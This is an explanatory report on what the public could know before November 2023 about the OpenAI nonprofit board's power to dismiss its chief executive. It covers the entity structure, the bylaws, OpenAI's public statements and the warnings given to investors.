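# What the public knew before November 2023 about the OpenAI board's power to fire its chief executive

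## Who could remove OpenAI's chief executive, and how?

OpenAI is the San Francisco developer of ChatGPT. In November 2023 it was a group of companies controlled by the board of a charity, OpenAI, Inc. On Friday 17 November that board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive and a co-founder, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. According to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*, four of the six directors made the decision: the co-founder Ilya Sutskever and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Altman and Greg Brockman, the chairman, held the other two seats. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes what followed. Brockman lost the chair and resigned as president the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive,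 and two days later the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch. On 20 November Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman, and nearly 670 of some 700 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive, with a new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo.

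OpenAI's board already had the right to dismiss the chief executive, although the dismissal surprised the company's investors. The charity's certificate of incorporation and bylaws had been on file with California's Registry of Charitable Trusts since August 2017. Those documents cover only the charity, not how its board came to control a business with a reported value of $80 billion to $90 billion. Three scholars of nonprofit law explained that in January 2024, two months after the dismissal, largely from OpenAI's own website and tax returns.

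### The chain of control

Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024), in *Board Control of a Charity’s Subsidiaries*, describe four entities, one above the other:

1. At the top was OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit corporation that Altman, Elon Musk and others founded in Delaware in 2015 (the OpenAI Nonprofit, for short). Its board of directors took the decisions.
2. The nonprofit was the sole owner of a limited liability company, OpenAI GP LLC, which managed the two entities below it.
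3. OpenAI GP LLC was the general partner of OpenAI LP, a limited partnership from 2019. In a limited partnership the general partner runs the business, while the limited partners put in money and leave the management alone. Employees and outside investors held stakes at this level, with a cap on their profits.
4. OpenAI LP was the majority owner of an operating company in which Microsoft had a minority stake, 49 percent by the scholars' account. OpenAI GP LLC was the manager of this company as well.

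The nonprofit's directors therefore governed the partnership and the operating company whatever the nonprofit's share of the profits, because they controlled the entity that managed both. That share may have been modest. Aprill and colleagues did not know the exact figure, but they inferred from the nonprofit's tax return that its interest in OpenAI LP was 50 percent or less. The nonprofit reported there that the operating company was not a "controlled entity" in one technical sense of the tax code, and a larger stake would have made it one.

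Other documents also place control with the nonprofit's board, but they differ slightly on the entities below it. Three days after the dismissal, Fortune (2023) reported on a map of the corporate structure from late 2022. The map showed the nonprofit with full governance rights over a holding company, whose minority owners included Microsoft, employees and venture capital firms. The operating company, which Aprill and colleagues call OpenAI LLC, is called OpenAI Global in OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023). Aestas was another investment vehicle in the group, so the full structure had more than four levels or branches.

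OpenAI had a tax reason for the arrangement as well as the stated one of protecting the mission. A charity that goes into business with private investors can lose its tax exemption if the investors' interests take over. Aprill and colleagues cite a 2003 federal appeals decision about St. David's, a nonprofit that had moved all its hospital assets into a partnership with a for-profit company. The court was willing to presume that such a partnership served mainly charitable ends if the nonprofit kept control of it. They also describe a 2004 ruling by the tax authorities on a joint venture owned equally by a university and a training company, each of which chose three of its six directors. The university kept its exemption because it alone approved the curriculum, materials and instructors. That ruling covers a different legal form, so OpenAI's lawyers did not have to follow it, but they borrowed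 from it. They gave the nonprofit much more control than the university had, with sole management of the business and no seats for the investors' side.

Altman was a director of the nonprofit and also ran its for-profit subsidiary. The nonprofit's board had indirect authority over posts in the business because it could direct OpenAI GP LLC, which managed the partnership and the operating company. The bylaws applied directly to any office in the nonprofit itself.

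### How a board dismisses an officer

Delaware has no separate statute for nonprofits and forms them under the same General Corporation Law as businesses. For corporations that issue no stock, Justia's *§ 114 Application of chapter to nonstock corporations* (2019) replaces "stockholders" with "members" and "board of directors" with "governing body". With those substitutions, Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* applies to nonprofits too, so the board manages the corporation's affairs, or others do so under its direction, unless the statute or the certificate provides otherwise. Under FindLaw's text of *Delaware Code Title 8. Corporations § 142. Officers*, an officer stays in post until a successor takes over or until an earlier resignation or removal, and the board fills a vacancy if the bylaws don't provide for filling it. These rules are defaults, and most of the detail of a dismissal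 comes from a corporation's own bylaws.

OpenAI's certificate of incorporation of December 2015 and bylaws of January 2016 are available as attachments to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with the California registry. Under the bylaws, the nonprofit's officers serve "at the pleasure of the Board", and the board may remove any of them with or without cause. The one qualification concerns an officer's rights under an employment contract, which would normally support a claim for money but not for the job. The directors therefore did not have to prove misconduct to dismiss a chief executive. Their statement about Altman's candour explained their decision, but the dismissal did not legally depend on the statement being true.

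Any two directors, or the president, could call a special meeting. Each director had to be given 48 hours' notice in person, by telephone or by electronic message, or four days' notice by post. The notice had to give the date, place and time, but the clause did not require it to state the business of the meeting. A majority of the directors in office made a quorum. Each director had one vote, and a majority of those present carried a decision. On a board of six, the quorum was therefore four, and a dismissal needed four votes if all six attended or three if only four did.

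The board could also act in writing without meeting, but only if every director consented. It could not remove a chief executive who was also a director this way unless he signed his own dismissal.

Removing a director was a different act under a different article of the bylaws. The right to elect and remove directors belonged to the corporation's members, and the bylaws made the directors the only members. A person became a member on joining the board and stopped being one on leaving it. The same people therefore acted in two capacities, and the rules for the two were not quite the same:

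| | Removing an officer | Removing a director |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The directors, as the board | The directors, as the members |
| Need for cause | None | None |
| Vote at a meeting | Majority of those present, with a majority in office as quorum | The same |
| Notice of a meeting | 48 hours, or four days by post | The same |
| Decision on paper | All directors must sign | A majority of all members must sign; no prior notice |
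| Signatures on a board of six | Six | Four |

Under the rules in the last two rows, four of the six directors, acting as members, could have removed the other two from the board by signing a paper. The two would immediately have ceased to be directors and members. The remaining four would then have been the whole board and could have dismissed the chief executive by unanimously signing a second paper. Neither step required a meeting or any warning to the people concerned.

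It is unclear whether the four directors acted this way in 2023. Confino (2023), in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, reports Brockman's statement that he had not known of the meeting at which the board dismissed Altman. A meeting held without one director's knowledge would not comply with the 2016 notice rule, but action by written consent would. Brockman's case also shows that removing a director is separate from removing an officer. His fellow directors took him off the board but kept him as president, an officer's post, from which he then resigned.

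The 2016 bylaws are an uncertain guide to 2023 because they were seven years old by then and the members could amend them at any time. The members probably had amended them by 2019. The bylaws allow no more than seven directors, and The Economist counted eight that year, so either the members had raised the limit or they were ignoring it. The rule on dismissing the chief executive seems to have lasted, though. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), a trade newsletter's summary of court papers, reports that the Columbia law professor David Schizer found that a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could fire the chief executive until October 2025. Since then, it has taken two-thirds of the non-employee directors of the for-profit company. The newsletter is a second-hand source, and Schizer was an expert witness for Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI, but his reading of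 the earlier period agrees with the 2016 bylaws.

A second difficulty is that OpenAI's own documents contradict each other. The 2015 certificate says the corporation has no members, but the bylaws adopted a month later have an article on members. The law firm Proskauer's *Recent Changes in Delaware Law Governing Not-for-Profit Corporations* (2011) explains that a lack of members does not invalidate what a nonstock corporation does. Where neither the certificate nor the bylaws set the conditions of membership, the text from the Delaware General Assembly treats whoever may elect the governing body as the members. A court filing carried by Law360 calls Musk "a member" of OpenAI until his resignation in February 2018, and says the same of Shivon Zilis, a former employee, from March 2019 to March 2023. This fits the bylaws, which made every director a member. The contradiction could matter to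 a lawyer challenging a director's removal, because the bylaws let the directors, acting as a board rather than as members, remove a director only so far as the certificate permits, and the certificate does not address this. It doesn't change the larger picture, since on any reading nobody outside the board had a vote.

### No shareholders above the board

Directors of an ordinary company can also dismiss the chief executive, but unlike OpenAI's directors, they are elected by shareholders. Shareholders who dislike a decision can elect new directors, who may reverse it. A founder with enough shares, or with shares that carry extra votes, can do the same.

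Investors in startups usually influence the hiring and firing of senior managers through the board, without waiting for a shareholders' vote. According to Fan and Nguyen, a venture capital firm normally invests in exchange for preferred shares, one or more board seats, and often a veto over major decisions. Together, such investors frequently hold most of the votes. In one court case Fan and Nguyen cite, a single firm, New Enterprise Associates, ended up with more than 65 percent of a company's stock and controlled its board. In another, the venture firm Sequoia came to own 60 percent of NetScaler, while the founder was left with 3 percent. The chief executive and directors of such a company have to keep the investors' confidence.

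OpenAI's nonprofit had no shareholders, because its certificate rules out capital stock. Investors bought into the entities below it, which the general partner managed. Microsoft had invested $13 billion but had no seat on the board. Confino, citing a report by Axios, writes that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, learned of the dismissal a minute before the public did. Another OpenAI investor told Fortune anonymously that the investors had heard nothing about it. Karen Brenner of New York University's Stern School of Business told Confino that the board could "essentially take decisions unilaterally", and found it odd that people who had provided so much capital had so little oversight of it.

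The directors also chose one another. Under the bylaws, the members elected the directors every year, and the members were the directors. Altman had proposed a similar arrangement before OpenAI existed, in an email to Musk of 20 November 2015 that OpenAI published only years later. He suggested a Delaware nonprofit with Musk, Sutskever and himself on the board, and two outsiders whom the board would elect by majority vote. In the week after the dismissal, The Economist called the board "answerable only to itself".

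OpenAI's directors had fiduciary duties, which are legal duties of loyalty and care, to the nonprofit and its charitable purposes. Delaware's attorney general can step in if directors neglect these duties, but Aprill and colleagues expect little enforcement because Delaware is "remarkably hands-off" with nonprofits and state regulators are short of money. California's attorney general may have had some authority over charitable assets in that state, but only Delaware has authority over the board's composition. Delaware allows only a nonprofit's members to sue on its behalf, and OpenAI's members were its directors. It was unclear whether anyone else could have sued without permission from the attorney general or a court.

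Because OpenAI's directors owed their duty to the charity, they had to ask whether Altman was advancing its purposes and whether they could still supervise him well enough to tell. If they concluded that he was not, or that they could not, a loss to investors was no legal objection to dismissing him. A board that answers to shareholders has to consider how a dismissal would affect the company's value. Schizer testified in 2026 that nonprofits have no owners, and that one of the board's most important tasks is to choose the chief executive, judge his work and discharge him if he fails to advance the mission, as Piedmont Exedra reported. By that standard, dismissing a chief executive is normal for a charity, though very few charities control an $80 billion company.

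The board chose its own members, but any four of the six directors could remove the other two without giving a reason, because removal took only a simple majority. Three directors were founders and three came from outside, so neither group could act against the other without winning over one of its members. In November 2023 Sutskever, a founder, sided with the three outsiders. If one outsider had sided with the founders instead, those four could have used the same clauses to remove the other two outsiders.

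### Formal and practical power

All of this concerns formal power, the legal right to make a decision. The board had almost complete formal power over the chief executive, whom it could remove by a bare majority, without cause or any outsider's consent. Practical power is the ability to make a decision last when staff, investors or business partners resist it. A board with a great deal of formal power may have little practical power. OpenAI's board was able to appoint two interim chief executives in three days, but it could not keep the company together under either of them.

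Practical power at OpenAI lay mostly outside the boardroom. Confino pointed to the computing resources on which OpenAI's technology ran, which Microsoft supplied and could withhold. The columnist Matt Levine went further, arguing, in Fortune's (2023) paraphrase, that Microsoft's billions had given it implicit control over OpenAI. That is too strong if it means control in the ordinary sense, because Microsoft learned of the chief executive's dismissal only a minute before everyone else. Microsoft could not stop the decision, but it could make the consequences severe once the board had acted. Aprill and colleagues concluded that Altman had gathered so much power within the company and in Silicon Valley that he, not the board, was in charge. All three judgments were made after 17 November 2023, when the outcome was known, so they are not evidence that anyone foresaw it.

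The board still held formal power while employees and investors pressed for Altman's return. According to Verfassungsblog (2026), a forum for legal commentary, the board had to resign in the end. That fairly describes the pressure on the directors, although D'Angelo kept his seat, but nobody could legally force them to leave. Under the 2016 rules, a director left the board by resigning, by losing an election among the directors, or by a vote of the directors as members, and only the members could fill the empty seats. Employees and investors had no vote, so they needed the consent of the people who had dismissed Altman to get him back.

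## What did OpenAI say publicly about the nonprofit's control?

Between March 2019 and the summer of 2023, OpenAI published four accounts of its structure: the announcement of its capped-profit partnership, a blog post by Altman, his written testimony to the US Senate, and a web page called "Our structure". All four said the OpenAI Nonprofit controlled the business, but none mentioned dismissing the chief executive. To determine whether the board could do that, a reader had to infer it from the general claim of control or find the nonprofit's bylaws.

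### The announcement of OpenAI LP, March 2019

OpenAI (2019) announced the partnership on 11 March 2019 in a post by Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who were directors of the nonprofit and employees of the new company. They expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff, and they knew of no existing legal form that would let them raise that money and still serve the mission. Under their "capped-profit" arrangement, each investor negotiated a maximum return in advance, which for the first round was 100 times the investment. Anything above the caps belonged to the OpenAI Nonprofit.

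OpenAI said that OpenAI LP "is controlled by OpenAI Nonprofit's board". It reproduced a clause from the investors' paperwork under which the nonprofit kept control, along with a notice to investors, which the next section covers with the other warnings. It also said OpenAI LP had a "primary fiduciary obligation" to advance the aims of the Charter, OpenAI's 2018 statement of principles. In the Charter, OpenAI promised, among other things, to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and to help it instead. The Charter has no procedure for enforcing its commitments and does not mention the board or the chief executive.

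Brockman and Sutskever described two rules for directors. Only a minority of the board could hold financial stakes in OpenAI LP at any one time. Only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where the interests of the limited partners, meaning investors and employees, might conflict with the mission, such as decisions about payouts. The board then had eight members, so at most three could hold stakes. Three of them, Brockman, Sutskever and Altman, were employees of OpenAI LP.

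The voting rule was stricter than the nonprofit's 2016 bylaws, which OpenAI had filed in California. Those bylaws allowed a contract to stand even if a director with an interest in it had voted for it, provided that either the director disclosed the interest and a majority of the disinterested directors approved in good faith, or the contract was fair to the corporation.

It is hard to tell whether the voting rule would have applied to the dismissal of a chief executive. If directors dismissed him for putting growth ahead of safety, they would arguably be settling a conflict between the limited partners and the mission, and directors with stakes would have had to abstain. If they dismissed him for personal misconduct, the rule would probably not apply. Brockman and Sutskever did not explain who would decide whether the rule applied. If it did, and two directors on a board of six held stakes,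 a dismissal might need three of the other four votes, or all four if the two abstaining directors still counted as present.

They did not define a financial stake either. Reid Hoffman, one of the directors from outside the company, had a charitable foundation that was among the first investors, and the post leaves open whether the foundation's money counted as his. (Whether the board really was independent is a question for a later section.)

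The announcement mentions Altman once, in its list of directors, as chief executive. It therefore presented him to readers as one of the people who exercised the nonprofit's control. In the post, OpenAI also announced that "OpenAI" would from then on mean the partnership, which employed about 100 people, and that the charity would be called "OpenAI Nonprofit". In ordinary speech, the chief executive of OpenAI was now the head of a business that the charity governed.

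OpenAI described its commitment to the mission as legal and personal, but kept some freedom to change the structure, saying "we may update our implementation as the world changes". It has since made at least one addition to the text on its website, a footnote explaining that the list of directors shows the board as of 11 March 2019.

### Three accounts from 2023

On 24 February 2023, after Microsoft had announced a new multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI, Altman published "Planning for AGI and beyond" on the company's website. Most of the post is about how to release increasingly capable systems, but one paragraph describes OpenAI's structure. Altman cited the Charter's promise to assist a rival and the cap on returns, then described a nonprofit that "governs us and lets us operate for the good of humanity" and "can override any for-profit interests". He wrote that this allowed OpenAI,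 for example, to cancel its equity obligations to shareholders if safety required it, and to sponsor a very large experiment in universal basic income.

Cancelling investors' equity is far more drastic than replacing a manager, so a reader who believed Altman about the equity would have had little reason to doubt that the nonprofit could replace a manager. But Altman said the nonprofit "lets us" do things, where "us" means the company he headed. He described the nonprofit as freeing the management from its investors and did not mention that it might have to restrain the management.

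The fullest statement under Altman's own name came in May, when he appeared before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, told the senators that an "unusual structure" kept the company focused on its long-term mission, and listed five provisions:

1. The principal entity was the nonprofit, a public charity.
2. The for-profit operations were subject to profit caps and sat under a subsidiary that the nonprofit "fully controlled".
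3. Each director had to perform fiduciary duties in furtherance of the nonprofit's mission. The nonprofit's principal beneficiary was humanity, "not OpenAI investors".
4. The board remained majority independent, and independent directors held no equity in OpenAI.
5. Binding legal commitments capped the profit of investors and employees, and the nonprofit kept all the remaining value.

He added that Microsoft had no board seat and did not control OpenAI, and that AGI technologies were reserved for the nonprofit to govern. The copy on OpenAI's website gives its submission date as 22 June 2023, five weeks after the 16 May hearing. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, dates the testimony to May, but both dates are well before the dismissal.

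The provision on independence differs from its 2019 counterpart. Brockman and Sutskever had described a limit on who could hold a stake and a rule barring stakeholders from certain votes. Altman described the board's composition at the time and left out the voting rule. His testimony does not show whether he omitted the rule for brevity or OpenAI had dropped it by then.

Altman also told the senators that independent experts should validate OpenAI's approach to safety. He said an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, had tested GPT-4's ability to act autonomously. He offered no comparable outside check on the five provisions, so the senators had to rely on Altman, whom the board was supposed to govern, for an account of the company's governance. He spoke more directly about the board in interviews that year.

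The fourth account is OpenAI's "Our structure" page, whose text OpenAI has since replaced. The page now describes the arrangement announced on 28 October 2025, with an OpenAI Foundation and a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. Aprill and colleagues quote an earlier version, which they read on 20 December 2023, a month after the dismissal. According to that version, the nonprofit was to "remain central to our structure and control the development of AGI", while the for-profit subsidiary was to raise the necessary resources and remain bound to the mission. The operating agreement that every investor and employee accepted, according to the page, gave the mission priority over everything else.

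In mid-2023 the page set out five governance points, most of which closely matched Altman's testimony. Unlike the testimony, it named OpenAI GP LLC as the company through which the nonprofit controlled the business. This was more precise than Brockman and Sutskever's 2019 description, which had equated the general partner with the nonprofit. The page also stated that Altman held no equity in OpenAI directly and that the board would determine when OpenAI had attained AGI. Microsoft's licences covered only technology that fell short of AGI, so by declaring that AGI had arrived, the directors could cut off the company's largest investor from its most valuable product.

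### Control over what?

Set side by side, the four accounts differ most in the decisions they assign to the nonprofit or its board.

| | OpenAI LP announcement, March 2019 | "Planning for AGI and beyond", February 2023 | Senate testimony, May 2023 | "Our structure", mid-2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the business | The nonprofit's board | The nonprofit | The nonprofit, "fully" | The nonprofit, through OpenAI GP LLC |
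| Decisions named | Payouts to investors and employees | Overriding for-profit interests, including cancelling equity | Governing AGI technologies | Deciding when OpenAI has attained AGI |
| Rules about directors | Minority may hold stakes; stakeholders barred from some votes | None | Majority independent; duty to the mission | Majority independent; duty to the mission |
| Dismissing the chief executive | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

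OpenAI promised that the nonprofit would have control over mission and profit, but left readers to infer that its board could remove the chief executive. How much this omission matters depends on how hard that was to infer.

Anyone familiar with company law could have worked out as early as 2019 that the board had the power to fire the chief executive. The board controlled the general partner, which gave it the final say over who ran the business unless some contract prevented it. Altman's statement that Microsoft had no board seat and no control ruled out the most obvious holder of a veto. The directors' duty to the mission also suggested a proper ground for dismissal.

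Companies rarely announce that their directors can dismiss the chief executive, because that is a normal part of a board's job, so OpenAI's silence is poor evidence that it wanted to hide the power. But OpenAI did spell out other things that hold for any charity, such as the directors' duty to its purposes, because it wanted to reassure people about a particular danger. In all four accounts, the danger was that investors might push the company to put returns ahead of safety, and each power the accounts mentioned was a safeguard against that. OpenAI gave no example of the board dealing with a different danger, a chief executive who misled it or disagreed with it about the mission. The signed accounts all came from directors who were also executives: Brockman and Sutskever in 2019, and Altman twice in 2023.

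Some things no reader could have deduced from these accounts, however carefully he read:

- how many votes a dismissal needed, and how much notice the directors had to give
- whether the board needed a reason
- whether Altman could vote on his own removal
- whether an employment contract protected him
- how the directors themselves came and went

The phrase "fully controlled" suggests that OpenAI's investors had not privately negotiated a veto over a change of chief executive. The public could have confirmed this only from the agreements themselves, and OpenAI had published just the extracts it chose.

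### What an outsider could check

OpenAI's 2016 bylaws, available in California's charity registry, explicitly gave the board the power to fire the chief executive, though OpenAI had not written them for the public. A journalist or investor who read them before November 2023 would have found most of the answers that OpenAI's public statements left out, at least for the rules as they stood in 2016.

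OpenAI's registry filings did not make clear how the board's power applied to Altman. Under the bylaws that OpenAI filed, the nonprofit's president is its chief executive officer and acts "subject to control of the Board". The president also presides at all board meetings, including any called to remove him. But the registration form filed with the bylaws lists Christopher Clark as president, and Altman only as a director. In the 2020 annual report to the same registry, Clark signed for OpenAI as chief operating officer and secretary, so someone else had presumably become president by then. A reader could guess that it was Altman, or that it made no difference because the board had power over the head of the partnership through the general partner. Both guesses are sensible, but the filings do not confirm either.

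The filed papers were also old. The December 2015 certificate of incorporation gave the corporation's specific purpose as funding research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence. In 2025, *Not for Private Gain* quoted OpenAI's articles as giving a different purpose, to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI must have amended the certificate in between, and the bylaws could have changed as well. In January 2024 Aprill and colleagues, specialists in this area of law, were still describing the charity's purposes in nearly the words of 2015.

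OpenAI gave a more recent account in its federal tax return for 2021. American charities file a return every year on Form 990, and ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a page in the news organisation's database of nonprofits, draws on OpenAI's returns from 2016 onwards. In the explanatory notes to the 2021 return, OpenAI said that it kept control of the partnership "through control of its general partner", and that the partnership agreement had to give the charity's purposes priority over maximising profits for the other participants. This agrees with what Brockman and Sutskever had written in 2019. It is still OpenAI's description of itself, although a false statement to the tax authorities carries penalties that a false blog post does not.

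The only part of the same notes that touches on the board's authority over the chief executive concerns pay. A committee of disinterested directors set the pay of the chief executive and other top managers, using data on comparable posts. According to the 2016 return, quoted in part on Siviq, a website with data from nonprofits' filings, the whole board had set the pay. The change suggests somewhat more attention to conflicts of interest. The power to set the chief executive's pay also implies that he was a subordinate, but it is weaker evidence of a power to fire him than a removal clause would be.

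OpenAI's public tax returns were out of date by November 2023. OpenAI submitted its return for 2021 on 15 November 2022, according to the header of its *Schedule R (Form 990)* (2022), and that return was still the latest publicly available when Aprill and colleagues looked in December 2023. It predated Microsoft's investment of January 2023, so if OpenAI had given up some control in exchange for that money, no public tax return would have shown it before the dismissal.

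An earlier filing had already become badly outdated in this way. AP's *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, published after the crisis, reports that OpenAI, applying for tax exemption in 2016, said it did not plan any joint ventures with for-profit organisations or any role in developing commercial products. By 2019 it had a for-profit partnership with outside investors. Nothing suggests that the answers were false when OpenAI gave them, but a reader who relied on them in 2019 would have been wrong about OpenAI's whole structure.

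In its Form 990 returns for 2016, 2020 and 2021, OpenAI also offered to let the public see its governing documents, conflict-of-interest policy and financial statements. Its answer each year was "Documents available upon request." Siviq quotes this from the 2020 return, and it also appears in the notes OpenAI attached for 2021. Federal law requires a charity to show its exemption application and recent returns to anyone who asks, but not its current bylaws, so this offer was voluntary. For an outsider, it was the most direct way to learn the rules for dismissing an officer. The offer covered only the charity's own documents, not the partnership's agreements with investors.

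OpenAI did not honor the offer when Wired asked for the records in December 2023, the month after the crisis. Wired reported in January, in "OpenAI Quietly Scrapped a Promise to Disclose Key Documents to the Public", that OpenAI had said its policy had changed and supplied only a limited financial statement that left out most of its operations. A spokesman said the company's practice since 2022 had been not to distribute further internal documents publicly.

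Wired made its request after the dismissal, so its experience does not prove that OpenAI would have refused an earlier one. The spokesman's date is harder to reconcile with the tax return, in which OpenAI repeated the offer in November 2022, unless the return described only the practice in 2021, the year it covered. Even so, anyone who read the return in the months before the dismissal would have read that OpenAI's bylaws were available on request, although by the company's later account they no longer were.

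## What were investors and employees told before they took a stake?

Everyone who took a stake in OpenAI's business signed an agreement that put the mission ahead of their money, and the paperwork began with a warning. OpenAI has published two versions of this warning. The first, called the purple notice after the coloured box around it, dates from 2019 and was for the limited partnership. In the later one, for OpenAI Global, LLC, the company in which Microsoft invested, OpenAI advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". OpenAI warned plainly in both notices that investors could lose money, but did not mention the chief executive in either.

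### The purple notice of 2019

The public could read the purple notice from 11 March 2019, when OpenAI reproduced it in its announcement. Aprill and colleagues transcribe it in full. It opens with the partnership's purpose, which is to advance the nonprofit's mission of safe AGI that benefits all of humanity. OpenAI then puts the general partner's duty to the mission and the Charter ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit". The general partner was the entity through which the nonprofit's board managed the business. The manager of a partnership normally owes loyalty to the partners who put in the money. They can normally object if it sacrifices their interests to another cause, but OpenAI's partners agreed in advance that the general partner might do so.

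Under the clause on profit, the partnership may never make a profit, which is true of any startup, and the general partner has no obligation to make one. OpenAI's investors could therefore lose money even if the business was able to make a profit, because the board could decide against it.

Under the notice's terms, the general partner could also put any or all of OpenAI's cash flow into research and development "without any obligation to the Limited Partners", meaning investors and employees. A profitable OpenAI could therefore go for years without distributing any profits to them. The notice refers to section 6.4 of the partnership agreement for details, but OpenAI did not publish that agreement with the announcement.

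Elsewhere in the announcement, OpenAI went further than the notice, telling investors and employees that the Charter would come first "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". It was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, to avoid a race, even if investors got reduced payouts or none. The warning that the partnership might never make a profit was realistic in 2019, because OpenAI had no plan for earning a return. It was working only on new technology, not on commercial products, and hoped to figure out how to make money once it had created safe AGI.

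### The advice to think of a donation

The notice for OpenAI Global begins with three lines that the purple notice lacks. They warn that investing in the company is high-risk, that investors could lose their capital contribution and see no return, and that it would be wise to think of an investment as a kind of donation, since it may be hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". Aprill and colleagues regard the statement about high risk as conventional, and the advice about donations as less common and more dramatic.

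That advice contains two warnings. An investor should be ready to lose all the money, as if it were a donation. The remark about a post-AGI world means that if OpenAI built AGI and the economy changed enough, even a very large payout might be worth little.

The rest of the notice closely follows the purple one, except that the duty to the mission now belongs to the company itself, and "Members", the usual term for the owners of a limited liability company, replaces "Limited Partners". In a May 2025 update to Not For Private Gain, Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, and four co-signatories wrote that OpenAI used this contract to change the company's legal duties to match the nonprofit's. They added that because the nonprofit's board also managed the company, the attorneys general of California and Delaware could enforce the mission against the business through their authority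 over the board.

Aprill and colleagues took the donation line from a copy of "Our structure" that they read a month after the dismissal, so this doesn't show that the line was public beforehand. Hedley and his co-signatories, however, quote the clause putting the mission above profit from a copy of the page that the Internet Archive captured on 29 July 2023. The page gave 28 June as the date of its last update. That part of the notice was therefore public at least three and a half months before the dismissal. They do not quote the donation line, but it belongs to the same notice and was very probably on the page too.

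The advice is older than OpenAI Global's notice. In the California version of a tax return labelled 2020, OpenAI quoted the cover sheet of the partnership agreement for OpenAI, L.P., where it had told investors that it would be wise to view any investment "in the spirit of a donation". The cover sheet also had the opening words of the purple notice. The exact date of the California filing is uncertain, but its federal counterpart, OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020, has a signature dated 15 November 2021. In the notes to the federal return, OpenAI said that charitable purposes took priority over other participants' profits but left out the advice about donations.

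By citing the warnings to regulators, OpenAI also used them to help protect the nonprofit's tax exemption.

### How the profit cap worked

OpenAI warned investors that they might get nothing, and it also capped their returns. The first round's cap was 100 times the investment, so an investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and the nonprofit would get the rest. The table shows four possible outcomes, assuming that the board paid the money out instead of reinvesting it.

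| What a $10 million stake would earn without a cap | The investor receives | The nonprofit receives from the excess |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| $200 million | $200 million | Nothing |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |

The cap applied only after a stake had returned 100 times what the investor paid for it. An investor who made 20 times their money, an excellent result for a venture fund, would have kept all of it.

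OpenAI justified the high multiple by the risk its first investors were taking, and expected to set lower ones in future rounds as it made progress. A lower cap meant that an investor had to take the possibility of total loss more seriously. Suppose an investor put in $10 million and believed that OpenAI would either reach the cap or return nothing. With a cap of 100 times, success would return $1 billion, so a 1 percent chance of it was enough to break even on average. With a cap of 20 times, the chance would have to be 5 percent.

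Rose Chan Loui, one of Aprill's two co-authors, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in 2024 that the cap on investors' returns was "a pretty high threshold". She took Microsoft's cap to be 100 times its investment, which would allow a return of $1 trillion on $10 billion. That figure is doubtful, since OpenAI's 2019 announcement gave the 100-times cap only for the first round and did not give the caps for later rounds. In May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that the for-profit company would become a public benefit corporation, with ordinary stock replacing the capped stakes.

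In the same announcement, OpenAI warned investors that they might get nothing back and made a very optimistic forecast. If it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and employees. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so OpenAI was telling investors that success would take it far beyond the caps.

### What the warnings left out

Together, the notices and the announcement warned investors that the business might never make a profit, that the board might spend any profit on research, that a merger might pay them nothing, that they might lose their whole investment, and that money might matter less in the future. All of these risks concern whether investors would receive money and what it would be worth.

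OpenAI did not tell investors in the notices who would run the company or how long he could expect to keep the job. It did not explain how his sudden dismissal might affect the value of a stake or a sale the holder had already planned, or whether the board would consult or even notify investors before replacing him. Companies that sell shares to the public commonly warn buyers that losing a few key people could damage the business. OpenAI's published warnings include nothing similar, though the full agreements might. According to Hedley and his co-signatories, OpenAI Global's operating agreement was still not public in May 2025.

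An attentive investor could have worked out part of what was missing. The clause that kept control with the nonprofit implied that its board could replace the chief executive, and the purple notice ruled out the most obvious objection, that doing so would cost investors money. But investors had to combine the two themselves, and could not learn from them how quickly the board could replace him.

Most of the dangers OpenAI described would develop slowly. Investors can see a company reinvesting its cash year after year and perhaps sell their stakes. But dismissing a chief executive can change the value of a stake in an afternoon, before the company has lost any revenue or changed its plans. OpenAI's investors had no formal means of delaying a dismissal. Three days after the November 2023 dismissal, Fortune described their position as a share in a "waterfall", which pays out profits to different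 groups in a set order, but gave them no influence.

The warnings also suited investors better than employees. Employees mainly contributed work, not capital, so advice to treat an investment as a donation had little to do with them. The board's freedom to reinvest the cash mattered more to them, because it meant that part of their pay might never arrive. Firing the chief executive could affect both the value of their stakes and their jobs, and the notices covered neither effect.

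### Did investors take the warnings seriously?

OpenAI may have seriously meant the warnings to put the risk on investors, who understood and accepted it. Or investors may have read the warnings as the eccentric wording of an unusual company and given them little weight because they expected large returns.

There is good evidence that OpenAI meant its warnings seriously. It put them at the top of the paperwork, wrote the same priorities into binding agreements, relied on those priorities in its tax filings and kept the main terms in the notice for OpenAI Global. Hoffman's charitable foundation could reasonably think of a risky investment as close to a donation. But Khosla Ventures, another of the first investors, was a venture capital firm. Such firms invest other people's money and have to try to return it with a profit, so Khosla can hardly have regarded its stake as a gift. OpenAI called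 its investors "mission-aligned", but that was its own description.

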